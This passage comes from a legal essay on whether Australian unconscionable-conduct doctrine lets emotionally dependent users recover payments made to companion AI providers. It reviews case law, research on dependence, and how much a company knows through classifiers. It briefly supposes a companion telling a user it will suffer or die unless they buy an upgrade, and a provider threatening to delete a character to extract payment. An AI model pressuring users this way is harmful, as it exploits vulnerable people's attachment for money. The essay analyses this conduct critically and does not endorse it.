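Users will have the most trouble with the last two rows. Mason CJ could infer dependence from Diprose's gift because no sensible person in Diprose's position would have made it. A modest monthly fee does not support that inference, because plenty of people with sound judgment pay for things they enjoy. The High Court said in *Thorne* that causation is easy to infer only where "ordinary motives" cannot reasonably explain a transaction. A user on a low income who had spent thousands of dollars on virtual gifts would have a stronger case, because the spending itself would need explaining.

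A user can also delete an app in seconds. Thorne could not leave Kennedy without losing her home, and a provider would say its customers risk nothing comparable. The user would have to prove that the obstacle was psychological, as Diprose did. A pattern of cancelling and coming back, or of buying again soon after deciding to stop, would be good evidence. A user who had never tried to leave would look more like Johnson.

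People don't normally consult a solicitor about an app subscription, so a court considering independent advice could instead ask whether the user had talked to anyone else about the spending. Some users may have nobody to ask except the companion, which is the seller's own product. That would count in the user's favour, but the lack of advice would count for much less if the user had friends available and preferred not to ask them.

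A provider might raise the more technical objection that Deane J's test requires a disability "in dealing with the other party". Diprose depended on Louth, the person he gave the house to, but a user depends on a character and pays a company, about which they may feel nothing. The objection fails under *Amadio*, where the couple had misplaced their trust in their son and not in the bank. The question is whether the condition impaired the person's judgment in the dealing with the defendant. It also wouldn't matter that the user managed the rest of their affairs well, since Diprose was practising law when he bought the house.

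### Knowing that the companion is a machine

The High Court's decisions are against an argument that providers may make, that a user who knows the companion is software cannot claim. Diprose knew that Louth did not love him, York knew the value of his land, and Thorne knew that her agreements were terrible. Each went ahead despite understanding a fact that might have been expected to stop them. Most dependent users would learn nothing new from an on-screen notice that the companion is an AI.

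Knowing that a companion is software does make it harder for a user to claim that they believed what it said about itself. Diprose also believed something false, and Deane J counted his vulnerability to that belief as part of his disability. If a companion says that it will suffer or die unless the user buys an upgrade, an adult who knows it is software cannot easily say that they believed this as Diprose believed Louth. They might reply that they were moved without quite believing it, as people are by films, but a judge may doubt that being moved amounts to a serious impairment of judgment.

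Some threats, however, are true, because a provider can delete a character or wipe its memory. Kennedy's threat was also true, since there would have been no wedding if Thorne had refused to sign. A user who pays because they cannot bear to lose three years of shared history may not be mistaken about anything. The loss is real to them and the provider controls whether it happens, so *Thorne* is a better guide than *Louth* in these cases.

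*Xu* remains the provider's best case on this point. A user who treats the companion as entertainment, and would say so if asked, has received the performance of affection they paid for. The user must show that at some point they stopped treating it as entertainment. Chat logs could help either side, since they might show someone playing a game, or someone who had stopped sleeping and was asking the companion whether they could afford another month.

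### Dependence that the provider helped create

In *Blomley* and *Amadio*, the weakness existed before the stronger party exploited it. A provider might therefore argue that a healthy adult who became attached through using its product had no disability to exploit. But the High Court has twice treated the stronger party's role in creating the disability as a reason to grant relief. In *Louth*, Deane J held that Louth had, to a significant extent, deliberately created Diprose's disability. According to the main judgment in *Thorne*, Kennedy had partly created Thorne's disability by imposing urgency and failing to offer her family any help in getting home. Nettle J thought he had, in effect, created it altogether.

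The comparison is not exact, because a companion AI provider may act earlier and more slowly than Louth or Kennedy did, by supplying the thing to which the user becomes attached. Louth and Kennedy each put someone who was already attached to them into a position where refusing seemed impossible. Louth did not make Diprose fall in love with her, but on the trial judge's findings she created the crisis. Kennedy brought Thorne to Australia and let the wedding preparations go ahead before he showed her the terms.

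An emotional attachment cannot be enough to establish a special disability, because good novelists and football clubs create attachments too. Gordon J warned in *Thorne*, when discussing undue influence, that it is "rhetorically powerful but conclusory" to describe someone's commitment as infatuation, and the same is true of describing a customer's loyalty as dependence. The user has to prove that the attachment seriously impaired their ability to judge whether to pay. If they prove that, it does not matter that they were well before they downloaded the app.

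## What the evidence shows about dependence on companion AI

A user who says that attachment impaired their judgment needs evidence that this can happen and that it happened to them. Published research is mainly about whether it can happen. Researchers have run randomised trials, followed users for as long as a year and coded private chat logs. Their findings conflict in places, and a provider's expert could quote nearly as much research as the user's expert.

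### How many Australians use it

In March 2026 the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, published *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report on four providers it had ordered to explain their safety practices. The report includes figures from a survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17. Of these children, 79% had used an AI chatbot, but only 8% had used one marketed as a companion, which suggests about 200,000 children nationally. Character.AI was the most popular companion, at 5%. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) gives the full survey results, with separate figures for companions and for general assistants such as ChatGPT.

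| Group | Used a general assistant | Used a companion |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 10 to 17, ever | 78% | 8% |
| Children aged 10 to 17, past four weeks | 65% | 4% |
| Children with a diagnosed mental health condition, ever | 81% | 17% |
| Parents of the children surveyed, ever | 87% | 5% |

Half of the children who had used an assistant had used it for something personal, such as advice about their health or a chat about their feelings. These children were about 39% of all those surveyed, several times the share who had ever opened a companion app.

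eSafety designed the survey to measure use and some kinds of harmful exchange, so it gives no rate of dependence. The children came from an online panel, and some may have hidden their use of companions from the parent who signed them up. The parents were mostly aged 35 to 54 and all had a child between 10 and 17, so their 5% is a poor guide to older or isolated adults. British figures are better for adults. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 people chosen to match the UK's adult population. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most had used general-purpose chatbots for it.

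### What the randomised trials found

A court would probably hear first about a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

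On average, participants finished slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one, and holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. Participants who talked to the chatbot longest each day were lonelier, socialised less and scored higher for dependence and problematic use. The user's expert would certainly quote that result, but participants chose how long to talk, so it doesn't show that the extra time caused these problems.

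The results from random assignment are less helpful to a claimant. After allowing for time spent, people told to discuss personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but less dependent. Text users became more dependent than users of either voice. Most participants were also far from dependent, with an average score after the first week of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Average use over the month was just over five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under half an hour. Most participants had never used a companion chatbot. The trial therefore provides little evidence about someone who spends whole evenings with one.

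Kirk and colleagues tested something closer to companion AI by changing how the chatbot behaved. They used a steering vector, a numerical adjustment to a model's internal workings, to make the same model friendlier or more distant by measured amounts. The friendlier versions expressed emotion and interest in the user, and claimed to have lived experiences. Each of the 2,028 adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

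People with the friendlier versions were about 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended, and about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Participants rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones in the first session, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth. About 23% of all participants grew sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less, which the researchers call a sign of dependency formation. The friendlier versions had no measurable effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing.

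This trial is the best evidence so far that a provider's choices can increase attachment, because participants were randomly assigned to different versions of the chatbot. It therefore supports a user's argument that the provider helped create their disability. But the average effect was small, and the most intensely friendly version produced less attachment than a moderately friendly one, so a court could not assume that more warmth always means more dependence. The trial's results on conversation topics also differ from those of Fang and colleagues. Participants who discussed emotional matters came to rely on the chatbot more than those who discussed politics, while in the earlier trial personal conversation was associated with less dependence. The different comparison groups may explain this, but opposing experts could each cite a large randomised trial.

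### Evidence of benefit or no effect

A provider would probably rely on a trial that compared a companion with an ordinary pastime. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or social health among the trial's 183 participants, and that the word games had proved more habit-forming four weeks after the trial. This is good evidence against treating every companion app as addictive, but a trial of that size could easily miss serious harm to a few vulnerable people.

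Other researchers have found benefits. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, mentions a 2026 study in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review backed by several governments, cites both *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* and the trial by Fang and colleagues. According to AI Governance Tracker's summary of the report, the review found more loneliness and less social engagement in a small share of companion users.

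Benefit and dependence can occur in the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research in which Liu and colleagues identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but scored higher for problematic use. A provider could therefore prove that its companion relieved a claimant's loneliness without proving that the claimant could judge whether to buy the next upgrade. The relief does show that the claimant got something for their money, but that matters more to exploitation and remedy than to special disability.

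### Following users and reading their messages

Month-long trials cannot show how dependence develops over years. The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. It found that people who had used the service intensively at the start later used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves. This is consistent with dependence growing after the first payment, which raises a legal problem.

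Zhang and colleagues found no direct link between heavy early use and wellbeing a year later. They did find a tiny indirect link through continued use, of about 0.03 of a standard deviation in wellbeing for each standard deviation in early intensity. Participants who used the chatbot more at the second survey also spent less time with other people in person. The researchers measured both at the same time, so they can't tell whether people saw others less because they used the chatbot or used the chatbot because they had less company. Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform.

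Some people may become attached through routine use of a general assistant. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined whom the 981 participants in Fang and colleagues' trial would rather talk to about personal problems. Among those who had held personal conversations with AI, preference for AI rose by 11.6% and preference for humans fell by 10.3%. Preferences hardly changed among those who had discussed impersonal topics. Shi and colleagues argue that people begin getting emotional support from AI unintentionally, while using it for something else, such as drafting a difficult email. Their argument is plausible, but the result is a stated preference from the same participants, so a court should not treat it as independent confirmation of the earlier trial.

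Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 people who already had an AI companion, then had 110 of them talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, participants' views of the new chatbot had begun to resemble their views of their own companions. A provider could argue from this that the way users relate to a chatbot comes from the users themselves, and that its product did little to cause their attachment. But all the participants had used companion AI before, so the study cannot show how their first attachment formed.

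*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, which is close to what a court would do with a claimant's own records. The study separated three ideas that a court could easily confuse. Reliance means turning to the AI for emotional support. Overreliance is reliance that has become compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the user's autonomy. Relational harm is a bad outcome with a real link to the AI, so distress about an unrelated event does not count.

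Human coders found relational harm in 10.5% of conversations and at least one behaviour relevant to overreliance in 63.2%. The most common of these behaviours were sharing details of private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, which many contented users also do. Only 9.8% of users' messages showed any behaviour relevant to overreliance, and five conversations accounted for about 61% of those messages. Most of the donors therefore seem nothing like Diprose, though a few might resemble him. Half of the records with usable dates covered only a few hours.

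Reddit posts give a fuller picture of dependence but are not reliable evidence of how common it is. Namvarpour and colleagues searched for words suggesting attachment and distress, used a language model to guess which writers were teenagers, and drew 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. The posts described comfort and practice for real relationships, but also disrupted schoolwork and social lives. Writers also described guilt and grief even though they knew the companion was artificial.

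### From the group to one claimant

Lonely people may choose to use companion AI heavily, so a link between loneliness and heavy use doesn't show which came first. The eSafety survey found companion use more common among children with mental health conditions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* mentions a survey in which about 90% of chatbot users were lonely, a far higher share than among comparable students. Researchers could test whether heavy use makes people lonely by randomly assigning them to long or short daily use, but this raises ethical problems because the product might harm them.

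This gap matters less to an *Amadio* claim because the user must prove that they were under a special disability when they paid, but not that the provider caused it. If a widower downloads a companion because grief has already clouded his judgment, that grief is part of his case. Cause matters much more if he argues that the provider created his disability, or sues in negligence for an illness.

It's also hard to tell whether a chatbot caused a particular person's dependence, even when researchers have shown a causal effect on average. Kirk and colleagues calculated that emotional conversations with a friendlier chatbot produced one extra case of their dependency pattern for every 11 people, compared with political conversations with a more distant one. Their figures imply that about 27% of the first group and 18% of the second showed the pattern, so about two in three of those who showed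 it in the first group would probably have shown it anyway. A civil court decides what is more likely than not, and on those numbers alone it could not find that the friendlier chatbot had caused any particular participant's pattern.

The same reasoning works against providers. A trial that finds no average effect on loneliness may include some participants who improved and others who got worse. Equity has never required a claimant to be typical, and most people whose relatives ask them for a guarantee do not end up like the Amadios. An expert who said only that "companion apps do not cause dependence" would not be addressing whether the particular claimant had become dependent.

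The widest gap is between questionnaire scores and decisions to pay. Fang and colleagues' dependence scale covers distress at being apart from the chatbot and feeling a need for it, but none of their four outcomes concerns money. Someone with a high score could still refuse an upgrade they couldn't afford, while someone with a moderate score might be unable to refuse to pay if the provider threatened to delete the character. Results for the same people can also differ between measures. In the 981-person trial, those who held personal conversations scored lower for dependence than those who could talk about anything, yet their preferences shifted further towards AI support.

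Kirk and colleagues did test behaviour, by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot at the end of the month. The 44% who did so had also reported much more sadness about parting than the others. The test shows that attachment can affect what people choose to do, but saying a short goodbye is very different from making a ruinous purchase, where a court would still need to know whether the user could weigh the cost.

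### Evidence about the claimant

Message logs could connect a user's state of mind to a particular payment. An expert could adapt Nguyen and colleagues' method, in which three to five people coded each conversation separately and then settled their disagreements. The expert would look near the date of a purchase for messages in which the user asked the companion whether to pay, said they couldn't afford it or described what they feared losing. A user who regularly let the companion decide how to deal with family and money would have stronger evidence than one who often told it they loved it.

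Of the 167 people who agreed to donate conversations, 37 supplied only screenshots of fragments, and only 63 of the other 130 supplied records with usable dates. Without dates, nobody can match a message to a payment, so a claimant should seek the provider's records and not rely on what they saved. Nguyen and colleagues also excluded 41 conversations that consisted only of role-play, because a character's words may not express the user's feelings. A provider would raise the same objection if a claimant offered their declarations of love as evidence.

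Software could help search years of messages, but someone would still have to read them. The language models that Nguyen and colleagues tested reliably found 12 of the 14 overreliance behaviours. They missed every example of users compulsively returning to the companion or saying they had no need to talk to anyone else. These two behaviours were the rarest in the sample and are among the most useful in court.

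Bank and app-store records would let a court compare the user's spending with their own past spending rather than with an average. The records should begin well before the user downloaded the app, to show what they normally spent on leisure. A rise from $20 to $200 a month could reflect a new hobby, but that is less likely if the user also stopped paying rent or buying medicine, or borrowed to keep paying for the companion. The user's income matters too, as it did in Johnson's case.

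A clinical assessment carries most weight if it dates from around the time of the payment. In *Nitopi*, the court knew the month in which the father took a test of mental function, so it could compare that date with the dates of his gifts. A psychologist who meets the user two years later can explain how grief or depression affects decisions, but has to reconstruct the user's condition from old records and the account of a user who now wants the money back. The psychologist should also examine whether the user understood the price, could compare it with other needs, and could act on that comparison. *Thorne* suggests that the ability to act may matter even when the user had the first two abilities.

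Failed attempts to stop using a chatbot may be the most persuasive evidence, because they suggest that the user had decided what was best for them but could not do it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 108 of the 439 people who returned for the second survey had stopped using the chatbot. A provider would cite that figure to show that leaving is ordinary, but it also makes a user who tried four times and failed look more unusual.

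Chat logs may be a poor place to find those attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recorded only one instance of compulsive return, and their coders agreed less about that behaviour than about any other for which they could calculate agreement. Account records of cancellations, deletions and new subscriptions would be more useful. But people cancel and resume film subscriptions without being under a disability, so the user would need to explain why they came back.

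Suppose a psychologist's notes from March record a patient's decision to stop using a companion AI, and account records show that the patient cancelled that week. Two nights later, the patient tells the companion that the rent is due and spends the rent money on restoring its memory. A court could infer that the patient's judgment about that purchase was impaired without relying on any research trial. If the only evidence about the patient were a high dependence score and a steady $20 subscription, even a much larger body of research would not be enough to support that inference.

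## Whether the company knew

The test also requires the provider to have known of the disability, or known enough to make taking the money unfair. The patient who spent the rent money on a companion's memory had told the companion that the rent was due, but quite possibly nobody at the provider read that message. In *Amadio*, by contrast, the bank's manager was in the couple's kitchen when they signed. A provider can take thousands of payments a day without any employee thinking about the people who make them, and the courts have not settled how much such a company must know.

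### Harry Kakavas and the casino

The strictest statement of the rule comes from *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne Limited* (2013), in which the High Court of Australia ruled against a gambler. Harry Kakavas lost $20.5 million playing baccarat at Crown's Melbourne casino between June 2005 and August 2006, and he sued to get it back. According to the judgment, he began gambling there in 1994, aged 27. That year he lost $110,000 of his father's money and defrauded a finance company of about $286,000. He blamed an addiction. Crown suspected that he was trying to get a lighter sentence, but it referred him to its program for problem gamblers, and in 1996 a psychologist, Bernard Healey, diagnosed him as a "classic pathological gambler". Crown knew that Healey was treating him.

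In 1995 Kakavas had also asked Crown to ban him, a step casinos call self-exclusion. Crown lifted that ban in 1998, after another psychologist reported that treatment had worked, but replaced it with a ban of its own because he faced armed robbery charges. He moved to the Gold Coast and prospered selling property, though he had himself banned from two more casinos. By 2004 Crown's executives had learned that he was gambling in Las Vegas, and they wanted his business back.

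Crown asked for a letter from a psychologist or psychiatrist saying that Kakavas no longer had a gambling problem. Healey declined to write one, and a senior Crown officer urged Kakavas to "try any psychologist". Crown let him in after the psychologist he found wrote that she was unable to assess whether he was suitable to return. She also passed on his statement that he had "conquered his past demons" and would ban himself again if he relapsed.

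He gambled at Crown on 28 occasions over the next 14 months and bet a total of $1.479 billion. Crown gave him free accommodation and the use of its private jet, and rebated some of his losses. When he ran out of money on one trip, Crown took him to his bank and matched the $345,000 he withdrew with credit. He lost all $690,000. But he sometimes won heavily, and in mid-March 2006 he was about $2.69 million ahead.

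Kakavas's second complaint concerned a 2000 order by the New South Wales police commissioner excluding him from a Sydney casino. Two Crown employees knew of the order within weeks, and several Crown documents mentioned it. Victoria later changed its law so that anyone under such an order could not enter a Victorian casino and, from July 2004, forfeited any winnings to the state. Kakavas was therefore risking money on bets he could not lawfully profit from. Neither he nor Crown's staff understood this, and Crown paid him when he won.

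### Why he lost

At trial Kakavas argued unsuccessfully that Crown had lured him back. In the High Court he argued instead that he could not make worthwhile decisions once at the table, and that Crown exploited this by letting him play. All seven judges rejected the claim in a single judgment.

The High Court held that Kakavas had no special disability. The trial judge had accepted that he was a pathological gambler but not that he was unable to stop. A psychologist called by Kakavas thought it "virtually impossible" for him to resist a casino's inducements. Crown's psychiatrist thought resisting was harder for him than for other people but still possible, and the High Court understood the trial judge to have preferred that view. Kakavas had stayed away from Crown for five months in the middle of the period. He had once spent a night at its hotel without placing a bet because Crown would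 not agree to the betting limit he wanted. The judges considered the exclusion order a legal restriction, not a personal disability.

The judges also held that Crown did not know enough. Its staff knew about the fraud, the treatment, the self-exclusions and Healey's refusal. The trial judge had found that Crown, if asked in 2004, might have admitted that the problem could return. But Kakavas presented himself as a successful businessman who could afford to lose, and the staff believed him. The judges thought Crown demanded a psychologist's letter out of caution, because he had repeatedly threatened to sue, and not because it knew he was ill. On the day of his last visit, he told an employee for the first time that he was worried about his losses. The employee advised him to "have a rest for a while", and Crown later refused his requests to come back.

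Kakavas had relied on a passage in *Amadio* where Mason J said that the stronger party need not actually know of the disadvantage if it is aware that one may exist, or is aware of facts that would raise the possibility in any reasonable person's mind. The High Court decided that he was describing wilful blindness, where someone deliberately does not ask because they suspect the answer. It refused to apply constructive notice, a rule of property law that treats a buyer of land as knowing whatever the usual investigations would have turned up. A claimant had to prove a predatory state of mind. In a commercial deal between parties bargaining at arm's length, it was not enough that the stronger one had overlooked the weaker one's situation or had not cared about it.

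Bigwood (2013), in *Still Curbing Unconscionability*, was comfortable with the result but not with this rule. The judges did not need the rule, because Kakavas had no special disability for Crown to know about. Bigwood accepted that the rule fits a doctrine about exploitation, since nobody can exploit a weakness without being aware of it, but thought it more important to ask whether the doctrine should be limited to exploitation.

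The rule strongly favours an indifferent provider, but one of the court's reasons carries less weight for companion AI. The judges doubted that Crown would have learned much by inquiring, because the answers depended on whether a confident salesman chose to cooperate. A companion AI provider may already hold two years of a user's messages, and may be able to learn from them how the user is coping without needing the user's cooperation.

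### What later judges made of the rule

Four years later, in *Thorne v Kennedy*, five High Court judges said that the stronger party must generally have known, or "ought to have known", of the special disadvantage and its effect. That phrase is hard to reconcile with *Kakavas*. The difference had little practical effect on Thorne's case, because Kennedy had helped to create her predicament and could hardly have been unaware of it.

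The High Court of Australia went further in *Stubbings v Jams 2 Pty Ltd* (2022), which involved a business that had arranged not to know about a borrower's circumstances. Stubbings was unemployed and had no regular income. *Unconscionable conduct*, a commentary on the case, explains that he owned two mortgaged properties and wanted to borrow against them to buy a third. The lenders never dealt with him directly. An intermediary at a law firm arranged a loan to a company he controlled, secured by his personal guarantee and all three properties. The intermediary also prepared two certificates of independent advice and sent Stubbings to an accountant and a lawyer to have them signed. The company defaulted on the loan.

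The court held that the lenders had acted unconscionably. According to the court's summary (High Court of Australia, 2022), a finding of actual knowledge was not essential, because the intermediary had "sufficient appreciation" of how vulnerable Stubbings was and how likely he was to suffer loss. Three of the judges dismissed the certificates as "window dressing". They added that when a lender keeps its distance from evidence of danger, such paperwork may itself point to an exploitative state of mind. A court might take the same view of a provider that made users tick a box declaring that they were not emotionally dependent. But *Stubbings* does not resolve cases where no individual at the provider has dealt with the user, because the intermediary met Stubbings, negotiated with him and could foresee the harm.

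The New South Wales Court of Appeal tried to reconcile these decisions in *Nitopi v Nitopi*, the case of the father's twelve payments to his daughter. The trial judge had found that the daughter was "on notice" of her father's condition and ought to have known about it. Leeming explains that Bell CJ separated two ideas that lawyers had been treating as one. Someone has constructive knowledge if the facts they already know would have shown an honest and reasonable person that the disability existed. They have only constructive notice if those facts would have prompted a reasonable person to ask. On this reading, constructive knowledge is enough for a claim, and *Kakavas* ruled out only constructive notice.

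Suppose an employee of a provider reads ten messages in which a user describes going without food to pay for the app, but the employee sees no cause for concern. The company has constructive knowledge, because an honest and reasonable reader would have understood the user's situation. If the employee instead sees only a complaint about a declined card, but would have found the messages by opening the chat log, the company has at most constructive notice.

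Constructive knowledge is still hard to prove. The appeal judges did not find that the daughter had it for five of the payments she received. Her father had told her he did not have dementia, no medical record from that time raised concerns about his mental ability, and he had managed to move money from Hong Kong to cover the gifts. The judges softened the requirement of a predatory state of mind, which Ward P took to mean only that the stronger party exploited the weaker one unconscientiously and with the necessary knowledge.

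Western Australia's Court of Appeal had earlier read *Kakavas* as excluding constructive knowledge too, and Bell CJ thought that reading may have been wrong. In *Stubbings*, three High Court judges said that *Kakavas* had approved the words "ought to know", but the passage they had in mind only records Kakavas's losing argument. Leeming considers the error harmless and treats *Stubbings* as the law. In a remark quoted by Bigwood and colleagues, however, the New South Wales court said in *Wakim v Senworth Capital* (2024) that there is "evident tension" in the authorities about how much the stronger party must know and whether indifference can be enough. Zheng and Jha (2024), in *Constructive Notice and Passive Retention Scenarios in Unconscionable Conduct Cases*, reply that the High Court's decisions do not have to be read as inconsistent.

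A provider might accept Bell CJ's distinction for family gifts and argue that *Kakavas* still governs arm's-length sales. Scholars have not settled that either: *An 'Each-Way' Bet on Kakavas* (2025) asks whether constructive knowledge can support a claim in commercial or in non-commercial cases. The provider's argument looks weak after *Stubbings*, which involved a commercial loan between strangers. Today, it is probably the case that constructive knowledge is enough and constructive notice is not, though a cautious claimant would also try to prove wilful blindness.

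### What a provider may have on file

A claimant's case is strongest if a member of staff knew about their particular situation. For example, a user might email the support team to say that they have spent their rent and cannot stop, and the team might reply with a discount on the next upgrade. The courts treated Mr Virgo's knowledge as the bank's, and two employees' knowledge of the exclusion order as Crown's. Such an email could therefore give the provider actual knowledge, if it arrived before the payment the user wants back.

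But companies divide up their work. One employee may handle a user's refund request while another reviews a report about the same user's suicidal messages, and neither knows about both. Some Australian statutes treat an employee's state of mind as the company's, but Bant (2025) notes in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* that even these require a single officer, employee or agent to have had the required state of mind. A claimant therefore cannot simply combine what the two employees knew.

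A provider may also run software that marks a user's account as "high dependence" without anyone looking at it. *Kakavas* makes it harder to rely on such records to prove knowledge. Crown's documents mentioned the exclusion order, but this did not help Kakavas because the judges asked what Crown's employees had understood, and nobody had worked out what the order meant. A flag on a user's account is more explicit because its purpose is to identify dependence. If a manager sees the flag and does nothing, how much the company knows depends on how reliable the flag is. If nobody ever sees it, a court that requires a person to have known will probably find no actual knowledge.

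Chat logs that nobody has read are weaker evidence of knowledge, however much they reveal. The user may feel that they told the company, since they dealt only with the companion. Whether they did so in law depends partly on whether the chatbot is the company's agent or its tool. Cheong and Zou describe a similar dispute about contracting software, which some scholars consider a mere tool and Lauren Scholz considers closer to an agent. If a companion were the company's agent, a court might attribute to the company whatever users told the companion. Jeannie Paterson and Elise Bant reject the agency view, partly because it could let businesses escape responsibility for what their software unexpectedly does. If the companion is a tool, the company has constructive notice of what the user wrote, because it could have looked.

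A provider may have a respectable reason for not searching users' conversations, because users expect privacy and it may have promised not to read them. That reason is less convincing if the provider already analyses them to personalise the companion or decide whom to offer an upgrade. If it searches for signs that a user will pay but not for signs that they cannot afford to, that starts to look like wilful blindness. The claimant would still have to prove that somebody suspected what a search would find.

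Statistics about all users are not enough by themselves to show that a provider knew a particular user was dependent. A provider that has found in its own research that 2% of its users are dependent still doesn't know which ones. Casinos have the same kind of information about gamblers. The judges in *Kakavas* remarked that high rollers typically have an abnormal interest in gambling and that an observer may struggle to tell which of them are ill.

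### What a classifier reveals about one user

An automated flag combines statistics with information about one person. Suppose, using invented figures, a provider has 1,000,000 users, of whom 2% are dependent. It runs a classifier, a program that sorts users by patterns in their messages and spending. The classifier correctly flags 90% of the dependent users and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Dependent | Not dependent | Total |
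|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18,000 | 49,000 | 67,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 931,000 | 933,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 67,000 people, of whom 18,000 (27%) are dependent. Most of the flags are wrong because dependent users are so rare that the small error rate among everyone else produces more flags than the high success rate among dependent users. The provider can be almost certain that it is taking money from thousands of dependent people on the list, but it knows only that any particular person on the list has roughly a one-in-four chance of being dependent.

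The flag does not give the provider actual knowledge, because an employee who assumed that a flagged user was dependent would be wrong nearly three times out of four. It does not give constructive knowledge either, at least if the flag is all the provider has, because an honest and reasonable person would conclude only that somebody should check whether the user was dependent. On Bell CJ's reading, a reason to check is only constructive notice, which is not enough, so the claim fails.

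Emotional dependence also does not always amount to a special disability. If one in ten of the dependent users could not judge whether to buy an upgrade, about 1,800 people on the list would have a special disability, or fewer than 3% of those flagged.

The provider can improve on the 27% by using other information it has, such as how much users spend. Suppose that 20% of its 10,000 highest-spending users are dependent and the classifier is equally accurate for them. It would flag 1,800 dependent users and 400 others, so a flag in that group would be right 82% of the time. The provider could also test all 67,000 flagged users again with another classifier of the same accuracy. That would leave 18,650 on the list, 87% of them dependent, if the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is an optimistic assumption if both read the same messages. Still, a provider that can easily check a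 weak flag will find it harder to argue that the flag told it too little.

Wilful blindness is therefore the claimant's best argument. None of these cases sets a percentage for how likely the suspected fact must be. In *Amadio* Mason J found it "inconceivable" that the possibility had not occurred to Mr Virgo. Crown might also have conceded a possibility, but it had at least asked for a psychologist's letter, even though the one it got was poor. A provider that flags 67,000 people and then orders its staff never to open the list has made no inquiry.

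Reviewing every flagged account for ten minutes would take about 11,000 hours, or roughly six people working full-time for a year, which is a large but not unreasonable amount of work. The stronger objection is that most reviews would intrude on people who are well. The trial judge in *Kakavas* warned that the signs of problem gambling are often ambiguous and that a wrong diagnosis can cause serious offence. A provider could reasonably refuse to have strangers read the intimate conversations of 49,000 healthy users. It would have less reason to refuse a milder step, such as showing flagged users their recent spending and asking them to confirm a large purchase the next day.

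The rule also discourages providers from building a classifier, because a provider without one has less to explain in court. *Stubbings* limits this advantage. If a provider cancels a planned classifier because its lawyers warn that the results would count as knowledge, a claimant who obtained that advice could use it as evidence of wilful blindness, though legal privilege might keep it out of court. But a start-up that never thought about the matter is only heedless, which is not enough under *Kakavas*.

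### Asking what the programmer knew

When software deals with the user, a court could ask what its programmers knew. Singapore's Court of Appeal did this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which Cheong and Zou discuss at length. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using automated software. In 2017 Quoine failed to update some critical systems, so its program could not retrieve outside prices, and few orders were left on the exchange. B2C2's software then sold cryptocurrency to two other users in 13 trades at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the buyers had been mistaken about the price and that the mistake undid the contracts.

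The majority included Robert French, who had presided in *Kakavas* as Australia's Chief Justice. They reasoned that software of this kind is deterministic and does exactly what its program tells it to do, so the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from programming until the contract was formed. The buyers' mistake would have mattered if the programmer had foreseen it, or should have, and had written the software to exploit it. It would also have mattered if the programmer or the software's user had discovered the mistake later and left the software running to profit from it. The majority found no such knowledge, and B2C2 won.

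Mance IJ, dissenting, thought it wrong to disregard circumstances that would normally be crucial just because the parties had used computers. He asked what an honest and reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have understood, and answered that any such trader would have seen at once that the system had broken down.

*Quoine* concerned the doctrine of mistake and does not bind Australian courts, but both approaches could apply to companion AI. The majority's approach works better than one might expect because, although a language model's replies are not deterministic in the relevant sense and no programmer foresees them all, much of the rest of an app is ordinary code. If a programmer writes a rule that shows an upgrade offer whenever a user mentions being alone, someone has decided in advance whom to target. The majority's reasoning also covers a manager who later learns whom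 the rule is reaching and leaves it on. But the programmer knows only about a type of user, not about the particular claimant.

Mance IJ's approach would help the claimant more. A court would imagine an honest person reading the conversation just before the payment went through and ask what that person would have understood. If the user had just written that they were spending the rent, the answer would be obvious. But this imaginary reader knows things that nobody at the company knew, and an Australian court that followed *Kakavas* would probably object that attributing this knowledge to the company amounts to constructive notice.

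### Finding knowledge in the company's systems

In *Catching the corporate conscience*, Bant criticises the English rule that a company knows only what its most senior people know. The rule is easiest to apply to small firms, where it is least needed, and it fails when a large company spreads information among many employees or automates the work. Bant has proposed that courts stop searching for a guilty individual and use a model called systems intentionality, in which a company's knowledge and intentions are embodied in the systems, policies and practices that it adopts and runs. People set up a system to achieve something, so a court can infer what the company meant to do from how the system works. The model applies even if software has replaced every human in the process.

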